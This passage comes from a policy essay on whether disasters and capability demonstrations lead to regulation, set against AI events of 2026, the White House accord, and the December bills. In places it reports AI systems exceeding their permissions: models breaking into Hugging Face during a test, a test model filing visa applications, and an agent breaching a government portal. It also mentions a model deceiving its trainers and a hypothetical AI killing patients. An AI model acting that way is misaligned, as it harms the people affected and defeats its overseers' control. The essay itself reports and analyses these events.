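- hire an independent outside auditor to check it again
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of this is compulsory. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that they were "morally binding" and that companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the agreement as a decision to keep self-regulation.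 The White House had been considering a self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on one in finance, since before OpenAI's disclosure, so its approach to self-regulation changed little over the summer.

The executive order that Trump signed the same day makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gives no legal force to the accord, which is a separate document.

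The accord resembles the promises that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, but its outside auditors and board committees make it more demanding, at least on paper. It also shows that the administration had moved toward regulation in the 70 days since OpenAI's disclosure, even though there was no election in that time. The administration had been moving that way since April, however, and it stopped well short of a binding rule.

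On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility".

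The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its members adopted a charter that gives them until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. They asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of a system through which companies would report hacks and other problems. They did not discuss new laws or rules, so their warning depends on the government's other powers over companies, such as ending contracts or restricting exports.

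The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some at a meeting in early December, and the White House published them on 3 December. Each company is to set up its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the first review by its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

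The accord could also make a law less likely, as the NIH guidelines of 1976 probably did for recombinant DNA, because opponents can say that somebody is already dealing with the problem. But the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, and the accord gives the task force no comparable penalty. The EU could already fine the companies under the AI Act, which it had started writing five years before the break-in.

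### Whether companies need permission to release a model

Between April and July, US officials held up AI model releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, although no American company formally needs the government's consent to release a model. Officials restricted Anthropic's models and, according to OpenAI, asked it to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the model widely available on 9 July after talks about safeguards. Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licences, and the administration denies running a licensing system in practice.

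The request to OpenAI is more revealing, because the government got a delay without issuing an order. Officials had already shown with Anthropic what they could do to a company, so a request was probably enough.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That suggests the practice continued into the winter, although the best-documented cases all date from April to July. It is fair to conclude that a leading American developer can no longer expect to release its most capable model over the objections of senior officials. It is much less certain that officials examine every such model, or that their objections would survive in court.

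This kind of consent would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own internal test of its models, one of them unreleased. A control on releases is a natural response to Mythos, where the fear was that criminals would get hold of the model. Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it ignores what companies do with models internally.

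### The midterms and the three bills of December

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections of November 2026 and take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy newsletter Transformer was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). It judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. The industry's campaign groups had done poorly, and groups that favour safety rules had done well.

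The elections brought in a new majority and removed the Speaker who had refused a vote in September. The main obstacle remains, since a bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

By 4 December Congress had three major proposals on frontier models before it, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

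| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
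| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It covers models that a company uses only internally, so it addresses the kind of risk the break-in exposed. It would also let the government require human oversight of AI research, and so in effect ban companies from fully automating it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but the bill's weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. A law signed in early 2027 would not fully apply until the second half of 2028.

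The MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval system for drugs. In May, a White House adviser suggested something similar, and the White House backed away from the idea within hours. Seven months later, a senator had put it in a bill, though he belongs to the opposition and has no Republican co-sponsor.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of those laws. Obernolte, the Republican who led that version, has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. If he would support federal rules only if they overrode state laws, Trahan may have lost her most useful ally by dropping that provision.

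Some supporters of a federal law do not want a strong one. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. He feared that passing it would "slam" the policy window shut, because Congress would think it had dealt with the problem. Hashim openly favours strong regulation, but the danger he describes is real. Congress left American drug law largely alone for 24 years after 1938, until the next disaster.

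The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors will have to reintroduce those bills, but people have at least begun to debate the texts.

### April and July as causes

We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether Mythos, which was mostly a demonstration, did more for federal legislation than the break-in, which did some harm, because the two came too close together. Only 105 days separate Anthropic's announcement from OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress rarely finishes anything in that time. The main House bills took shape between the two events and were being debated publicly just after the second.

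When Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, Ted Lieu's office said in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that it addressed "the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the break-in and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came soon after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. If he is right, Mythos led officials to take the July incident more seriously than they would have a year earlier.

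The events of July seem to have changed what people wanted to regulate more than whether they wanted to regulate at all. The proposed rules on testing and release mostly date from April to June, and they fit a fear that a powerful model will reach the wrong people. The accord's clause on models that hack in unintended ways, the task force's reporting system and the SAFE AI Act's coverage of internal use fit the summer's incidents far better. The wording of these proposals is only moderate evidence, since specialists had worried about models escaping their developers' control for years before either event.

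The burst of activity in Congress followed the employees' warnings in September more closely than it followed any incident, which makes it harder to attribute to an incident. The elections also make the cause of any new law harder to identify. In 1958 and 1962, Congress passed laws it had previously blocked with no election in between, so the influence of Sputnik and thalidomide was fairly easy to see. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, a new majority will have passed it, and the election may have contributed more than either Mythos or the break-in.

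## Which kind of event leads to regulation more reliably

Across the nine cases, harm incidents have led to restrictions a little more reliably than capability demonstrations. The difference may be due more to timing than to the harm itself. A product usually has to be on sale for a while before it hurts many people, and by then there is often a regulator or an unfinished bill. A demonstration tends to come earlier, when no regulator is responsible for the technology and there is no bill to vote on.

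### The nine cases side by side

The table lists the main event from each case and the American response to it, except for ChatGPT, where other governments acted first. The time counts start when the public learned of each event.

| Event | Kind | Who caused it | Proposal ready? | Days to first binding rule | What it restricted or promoted | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Mixed, but Americans saw mainly a demonstration | US government | Yes, but Congress rejected it | 360 | Restricted private ownership and information, promoted weapons | In force |
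| Sputnik, 1957 | Demonstration | Rival government | Partly | No limits on the technology (298 to the law creating NASA) | Promoted space research and science teaching | NASA and ARPA still running |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Harm abroad, largely a near miss at home | Drug companies | Yes | 87 | Restricted the sale of new drugs | In force |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Demonstration | Scientists | No | About 700 | Restricted federally funded experiments | In force, but much looser |
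| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Near miss | Power company | No bill, but a regulator with powers | 64 at most | Restricted the running of reactors | Wider rules in force |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Demonstration | AI company | In the EU and China, not in the US | 120 in Italy, 258 in China | Restricted chatbots, later powerful models | Too early |
| Chatbot deaths, 2024 | Harm | AI companies | None known | 198 | Restricted companion chatbots in New York | Too early |
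| Mythos, April 2026 | Demonstration | AI company | Partly, in state laws | 66 | Restricted two models for 18 days | Too early, but the first rule has gone |
| OpenAI break-in, July 2026 | Mixed | AI company's models | Yes | None by 4 December | Led to a voluntary accord | Too early |

Sputnik led almost entirely to promotion and Hiroshima led to a good deal of it, while no harm incident in the table led to any. This is the clearest difference between the two kinds of event, but it depends on two cases that both involved weapons, so it may instead be a difference between military and civilian technology.

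How quickly rules followed an event had little to do with the kind of event. The four quickest rules followed a near miss, two demonstrations and a harm incident. In three of those cases (Three Mile Island, Mythos and ChatGPT in Italy), officials used powers they already had or claimed to have. In the fourth, thalidomide, Congress already had a bill pending. Legislatures that started with less in place took between six months and a year.

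Nine cases are far too few to support a percentage, and small choices change the results. If the table followed thalidomide in West Germany, the 87 days would become more than two years. If Dolly the sheep replaced recombinant DNA, the 700 days would become less than one year, because California banned human cloning in 1997. Four of the nine events are also too recent for anyone to know what will last. All five older events left something in place, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember events partly for what they left behind.

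### Evidence from many events

Researchers can avoid relying on memorable cases by collecting every event of one kind and checking what followed. Mass shootings suit this method because the United States has had many, and fifty state legislatures can respond to them.

In a 2020 article (summarised in UCLA Anderson Review), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin analysed state gun legislation from 1989 to 2014. They compared a state's legislation in the year after a mass shooting with its legislation in other years and with that of other states. Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills after a shooting. Per death, mass shootings prompted dozens of times as many bills as ordinary gun murders did, so these events clearly focus attention.

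The gun laws that passed after a shooting depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The study found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic legislatures. Both parties were responding to the same kind of harm, but they disagreed about whether the problem was too many guns or too few people able to defend themselves. An event can put a subject on the agenda without determining whether legislators tighten or loosen the rules.

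The closest comparable study of technology accidents also found that disasters change legislators' minds less than one might expect. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Matthew Kahn (2007) looked at votes in the US House of Representatives after five accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Of the 380 environmental votes in his data, from 1973 to 2002, fifteen were on bills tied to one of the accidents. He could compare how a member voted on those fifteen with how the same member voted on other environmental bills in the same year.

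On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on a bill tied to an accident. Kahn attributes this to accidents changing which bills come up. Sponsors of the accident bills had voted with environmentalists about 73% of the time over their careers, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills, and they probably proposed more ambitious laws. Once he allowed for the sponsor's record, most of the effect disappeared. The accidents emboldened people who already wanted regulation but, on average, did little to convert anyone else.

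For example, the House voted in 1975, before any of the five accidents, on whether to make the nuclear industry liable for more of the damage from an accident. It voted on the same question in 1987, after both nuclear accidents. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the change to opposing it, and only five switched the other way.

The average combines very different results, though. Members were 15 points more likely to support the environmentalist side on Love Canal bills and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Kahn also took his votes from a campaign group's scorecard, which mostly leaves out measures that nearly everyone supported. Those could be the measures that an accident made uncontroversial, and a study of close votes will miss that effect. In 1989, for example, the House passed its main oil-spill bill by 375 votes to 5.

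Results for natural disasters are even more negative. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries whose governments had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-prevention activities, such as early warning, from 1 to 5. It found no association between the change in a country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015 and whether disasters in the first period had been more frequent or more severe than that country's historical norm.

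Disasters had no such effect. Most countries (63) reported improvement, but those with worse disasters did not improve more. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or money lost. Swaziland improved the most, although disasters had affected fewer people there than usual. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually large economic losses, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement and Japan reported none.

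Japan's score shows no change after the disasters of 2011, which included the Fukushima meltdowns, even though Japan then replaced its nuclear regulator. The measure therefore misses something important. Governments also scored themselves, on a scale that changes slowly. The study is good evidence that disasters do not generally lead governments to prepare better, but weaker evidence about whether an exceptional disaster can produce a particular law.

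Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, found that past corporate scandals helped predict new regulations, even after accounting for past levels of regulation. They searched newspapers and legal records in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 and identified 2,244 scandals, such as accounting frauds, and 1,081 new regulations. The link held overall and was statistically significant in 14 of the 26 countries.

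New regulations also predicted more scandals later, perhaps because a rule makes misconduct easier to recognise, or because companies move their misconduct to areas the rule does not cover. Scandals predicted regulation only between 1946 and the early 1970s. Since then, the 26 countries have together had about 33 scandals a year, so almost any new rule closely follows some scandal, and it is hard to tell cause from coincidence with this test. Explaining a new AI law by the latest AI incident has the same problem.

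Nuclear accidents seem to have encouraged governments to support other sources of energy. In *Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?*, Emam, Grebel and Tudor (2020) counted the renewable energy policies in 34 rich countries from 1980 to 2015. The number rose after nuclear accidents, and the effect faded over about seven years, which is a very long time for a policy window. But the study covers only three accidents: Chernobyl, Fukushima, and a smaller one at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999. The date of each accident was the same for all 34 countries, so other changes around then, such as cheaper solar panels or new climate agreements, could account for some of the rise. After Chernobyl, the worst of the three, they found no effect on research funding or on policies that spread renewable technology. The study also measured support for renewable energy, such as wind farm subsidies,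 which a country can increase without regulating its reactors more strictly.

These studies agree most on the early stages of Herweg's agenda window. Events reliably produce coverage, hearings and bills, but they produce laws much less reliably. In *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) call this gap an "attention–policy translation failure" in the case of climate disasters. None of the studies compares harm incidents with capability demonstrations, because demonstrations are too rare and too varied to count in the same way. A statistical study of AI incidents would need a fairly complete list of them. In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) examined the existing databases of AI incidents and supports collecting such data so that flexible rules can change as the data accumulates.

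### Famous events and forgotten ones

Someone who starts with well-known regulations and looks back for a cause will nearly always find an accident, because accidents are common. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this selection bias in *Recalibrating risk*. For their edited book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, they chose cases in which regulation had typically followed, because they wanted to learn how crises change rules, not how often. They suggest that mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be American crises that changed little. Regulation can also come without a crisis, as it did in 1990 when Congress created a programme to reduce acid rain.

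The bias also affects official advice. OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025) names recurring serious accidents as the main driver of new rules on chemical plants. That is very likely true of the rules that exist, but it doesn't show how many accidents led to no new rule.

Two data scandals led to less regulation than thalidomide did. In September 2017 Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, announced that hackers had stolen personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. They had used a software flaw for which a fix had been available for months. Congress held hearings, and members proposed laws on data security and on notifying victims. The main change Congress enacted, 259 days after the announcement, was a right to freeze one's credit file for free, which was part of a law that mostly loosened bank rules.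 In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle with regulators and states.

In March 2018, six months after the Equifax news, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress for two days in April, and the FTC fined the company $5 billion the following year. Senators of both parties talked about a general privacy law, but Congress did not pass one in the next five years.

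California passed a privacy law 103 days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had spent months collecting signatures to put a privacy law on the ballot, and Facebook stopped funding the campaign against it after the scandal. Legislators passed a similar law in June so that he would withdraw his. The scandal therefore counts as a success in California but a null case at the federal level, where the harm was the same but there was no ready-made proposal with a deadline.

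### Other explanations

If the kind of event explains so little, other differences between the cases must explain more, and the most popular candidate is visible victims. Researchers from Oregon State University and Harvard studied local policy after 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017. Inquirer Technology's *Media coverage of disasters urges policy change* reports that deaths and heavy media coverage were the two main factors that made a change likely. The changes were modest, such as tornado shelters and firebreaks. According to Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change*, some communities changed nothing, and the researchers did not look at places without such an event, so it is unclear how many shelters would have been built anyway.

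Victims probably make regulation more likely, since few politicians want to publicly oppose bereaved parents, but having more victims doesn't reliably lead to faster or broader regulation. West Germany had by far the most thalidomide victims of the three countries compared earlier and took the longest to pass a full approval law. Three Mile Island had almost no victims, yet it led to changes at every reactor in the United States. The absence of victims may still help explain the Equifax case, in which many people lost a little privacy but hardly anyone could point to an injury.

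A clear cause matters less than one might think, at least for domestic law. Investigators knew exactly how hackers got into Equifax, whereas companies still dispute whether chatbots caused the deaths of teenagers, yet New York and California passed chatbot laws anyway. Legislators seem to need an explanation that voters find believable, rather than proof.

Ready-made proposals have a better record. They help explain why the 1962 drug law passed quickly and why California acted on privacy when Congress did not. But they are not sufficient, because Congress had bills on data security before the Equifax breach and bills on AI before the OpenAI break-in, and passed neither set. The proposals may also result from earlier events. Much of the aviation security law of 2001 came from debates that followed the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. Studying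 one event at a time therefore attributes effects of earlier events to the last one in a series.

The best predictor of how quickly regulation follows an event is whether a relevant agency already exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Italian data protection authority and the US Commerce Department all acted within about four months, and none of them needed a legislative vote. Even the Equifax breach eventually led to a binding rule, when the FTC tightened its data-security requirements for financial companies in 2021. But agencies tend to act within their existing powers and habits. Italy, for example, treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem because it had a privacy regulator.

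Industry opposition affects what a law contains more than whether it appears. The sponsors of California's AI bills got a law after dropping most of what companies objected to. In Congress, Matthew Kahn found that after an accident, House members who took no corporate donations became 5.7 points more likely to vote with environmentalists. That figure fell by 7.5 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the corporate share of a member's donations. Donations both follow and shape a member's views, so the money may be a sign of opposition rather than its cause. The main exception is the 1962 drug law, which passed over a strong industry's objections, though without the patent provision the industry disliked most.

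Competition from a foreign rival mostly affects whether governments promote a technology or restrict it. It helps explain why Sputnik led to spending, why France and Germany turned against strict rules for AI models in 2023, and why President Trump called off a signing in May 2026. Dolly the cloned sheep did not start a race between countries, and many governments banned human cloning.

These explanations are hard to separate from the kind of event, because harm incidents often involve established products, which already have regulators, critics and draft bills. The fairest comparison would hold the technology and the country constant, and chatbots in the United States come close to that. More than a year passed after ChatGPT's release before any state enacted a broad AI law, whereas New York had a binding rule on companion chatbots 198 days after the Setzer story. That comparison favours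 harm incidents, but the deaths became news almost two years after ChatGPT's release, when legislators knew what a chatbot was, and the rules they passed required far less of companies. Demonstrations of a broad capability also raise broad questions, which take longer to settle.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Treaties are harder to get than laws, since no government can outvote another. Writers on AI governance have looked back at Chernobyl, the ozone layer and recent epidemics and proposed five conditions under which a shock is likely to produce an international agreement:

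- an institution that already has technical experts and the standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders, so that several countries have a stake
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

Chernobyl met all five, and governments adopted two conventions within five months. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. COVID-19 crossed every border, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty is legally binding, but it has no means of direct enforcement and the United States is not part of it. Governments also postponed a central dispute about sharing samples of new pathogens.

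The conditions are sensible, but they were drawn from a handful of cases, so they would be expected to fit those cases. "Political incentives that favour cooperation" is also nearly circular as an explanation of why governments agree. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a partial exception, because it banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit before any country had put one there.

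Ozone depletion is a harder test than Chernobyl because scientists predicted it before anybody could see the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured a loss, and the chemical industry disputed the theory for years. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so a scientific prediction led to a binding rule without a focusing event.

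International action was slower. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and further talks but restricted nothing. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 853 days after that report, on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

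The Montreal Protocol met some of the five conditions well. The UN Environment Programme had been running negotiations for years, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was good at brokering compromises. Every country would lose some protection from the sun if the ozone layer thinned. In Washington, Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty in an administration that disliked regulation. But the cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain when governments signed. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole announced convincing evidence that CFCs were responsible.

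Substitutes for CFCs weren't fully ready either. DuPont, the largest producer, had slowed its work on alternatives because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. It began to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to do well in a market where everyone had to switch. The promise of a substitute was enough to weaken the opposition, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to finish developing it.

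How much the ozone hole contributed is open to dispute. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence because the talks were already under way and delegates could not assume that CFCs had caused it. He may be right about the negotiations, but maps of the hole made an abstract calculation easy for people outside them to grasp, and probably made it harder for politicians to side with the makers of spray cans.

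The first version of the treaty was too weak to save the ozone layer, but it let governments tighten the limits as evidence came in. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every country has since joined, and the use of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 98% from its 1990 level.

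## When AI oversight can be enacted

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested heavily, customers depend on the product, and any change is slow and expensive.

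The NIH regulated recombinant DNA early and had to loosen its rules because biologists had overestimated the risks. By the time new rules followed Three Mile Island, utilities had already half-built dozens of reactors and had to pay to change them. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

An accident that reveals the harm while the technology is still easy to change would offer a way out of the dilemma. This is largely why a warning shot appeals to people who want strict rules for AI.

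### Waiting for a warning shot

Some advocates accept that strict AI rules are politically impossible today and expect a limited disaster to make them possible. The American drug law of 1938 is probably their best precedent. Its drafters thought Congress would never require approval before sale, but Congress required it within nine months of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

Anton Leicht, who had earlier warned advocates against using the ChatGPT window too soon, thinks they rely too much on the hope of a useful shock. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he argues that one may never come. Safeguards could stop amateurs from causing minor damage with AI, so that the first serious attack is an enormous one by a determined group. Job losses could appear as slightly fewer vacancies each month, with no single event to make headlines. He also thinks that near misses attract too little attention to change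 policy.

His point about near misses now looks partly wrong, because the Mythos announcement and the OpenAI break-in got the attention of the White House and Congress despite doing little damage. But neither had led to a lasting binding rule by early December 2026, so he may still be right about the effect of near misses on legislation.

Leicht's second worry is that people will not trace the harm to AI in time. After a large cyberattack, the public would first hear about power cuts and ransom demands, and learn much later what software the attackers had used. By then, legislators would have tightened the security rules for power companies but added none for AI models. An engineered disease could be even harder to trace, since governments were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19 years after it appeared.

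The incidents of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers of Hugging Face within days of the first report, but the Australian government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. Criminals would be even less forthcoming than a company. Harm to individual users is also hard to trace. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a panel in Dublin where Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said that building a case for action on social media had required whistleblowers and companies' internal studies. He said that chatbot conversations are even harder to study because they are often private and one-to-one.

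A shock may also draw attention to the wrong issue. Leicht gives the example of a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Legislators would pass rules on fake videos, and people who work on the dangers of powerful models would have little influence over those rules. He thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and are harder to persuade afterwards.

The laws on companion chatbots and fake nudes were narrow, but they did not use up legislators' interest in AI. California enacted its law on frontier models and its law on companion chatbots in the same autumn. The idea that only the first shock counts also fits poorly with 2026, because Mythos seems to have made officials take the July break-in more seriously.

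Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, has a different objection. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story, and some of those still following it start a debate about end-of-life care.

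Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she had long thought about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, and she changed careers within months. But she thinks AI safety experts wasted other chances. She says they had agreed that a model caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development, but when an Anthropic experiment found something close to this, they argued about whether it counted.

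The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on Elmore's post, goes further and argues that the idea of a warning shot is circular, because people who say they will act after one are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. In Branwen's view, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot by definition, so anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a minor bug.

The reaction to the July break-in supports much of this, since Hugging Face's chief executive took it as an argument for open models and others as an argument for restricting them. However, Elmore's theory is hard to test, because one can always explain a failed warning by saying the public was not ready. She may also overrate the public's importance. Kingdon's theory requires specialists with a workable proposal and politicians with a reason to adopt it. In 1958, Congress passed laws in response to Sputnik even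 though most Americans had stayed fairly calm about it.

### Whether concern can grow without a disaster

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks governments could act without a disaster. He says concern about AI has grown steadily during his fifteen years in the field, and very quickly since the beginning of 2026. He thinks most people would care about the danger if they understood it, so public statements and smaller incidents could be enough to prompt action. He also argues that past disasters are a poor guide because they rarely threatened the people in power. A politician could survive a drug scandal, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so he thinks politicians should treat it like the threat of war.

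The best evidence for Krueger's view is the American ban on most CFC spray cans in 1978, which followed a scientific prediction. The September 2026 warnings by employees of AI companies also moved Congress more than the August incidents did.

His comparison with nuclear weapons supports his argument less well. He points out that governments understood the bomb's power before anyone had seen one explode, and that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament. But both kept building bombs throughout the talks. Politicians who believe a technology could kill them may decide to restrict it or to get it before their rivals do.

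### Why a shock may not slow a race

This second possibility is the subject of a game-theoretic model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who are racing to deploy an AI system powerful enough to dominate the other. V is the value of winning and I is the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, both sides suffer damage D. The loser of the race gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

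- for the side that deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other side, SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each side wants to go first if the first payoff is larger than the second, which is true when V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π]. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe, D, has no effect on the decision to race.

As a hypothetical example, let I be 1, π be one half and S be zero, so that each side does better by going first once V is above 2. If D is 10, deployment is worth the risk only when V is above 12. When V is between 2 and 12, both sides rush to deploy even though whichever deploys first expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles to 20, the upper limit rises to 22 and the lower limit stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

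Fear can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose D is 10 and a developer believes its rival is ten percentage points less likely to deploy safely. The value at which it wants to go first then falls from 2 to zero. Tan concludes that a warning shot, which raises people's estimates of D, would not slow the race by itself and might accelerate it.

The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway, and just as unsafely, so that holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. If one side's restraint made the other more likely to wait, D would matter again. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the AI race has already begun. The model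 also has only two players, equally strong and equally exposed. Tan argues that adding players would not change the result, but leaves unequal exposure to later research.

The conclusion about warning shots also assumes that an accident changes only the estimate of D. A real accident would probably teach developers that their systems are less safe than they thought, which lowers π, and π does not cancel out. If π falls from one half to one quarter in the example with D at 10, the value at which a developer gains by going first doubles from 2 to 4. The race would slow a little, but deployment would not be worth the risk until V reached 34.

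According to Tan, a shock can slow the race if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One method is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the penalty would have to be twice D, the cost of global ruin. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much, but a smaller sum would still help. The other method is to share the prize. In the example with D at 10, the loser would have to receive about 45% of it.

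Tan's result is about competitors, so it doesn't rule out a shock leading to a law. A legislature can bind every company in its territory at once, which changes their payoffs in the way the model requires. The model gives less reason for optimism about races between countries, because no legislature can bind them.

### Laws made in a hurry

Even if a shock produces a law, the law may be a bad one, as the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. News coverage makes examples easier to remember, so more people believe in the danger and talk about it, which produces more coverage. People with doubts keep quiet because they do not want to seem heartless. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and note that activists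 and companies can start one on purpose.

One of their main examples is the Love Canal chemical dump. Alarm over it helped pass the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste, although they considered the evidence of serious harm to residents weak. They proposed protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and giving the public an accessible database of scientific information on risks. They did not want to silence campaigns like the one over Love Canal, because such campaigns sometimes do good.

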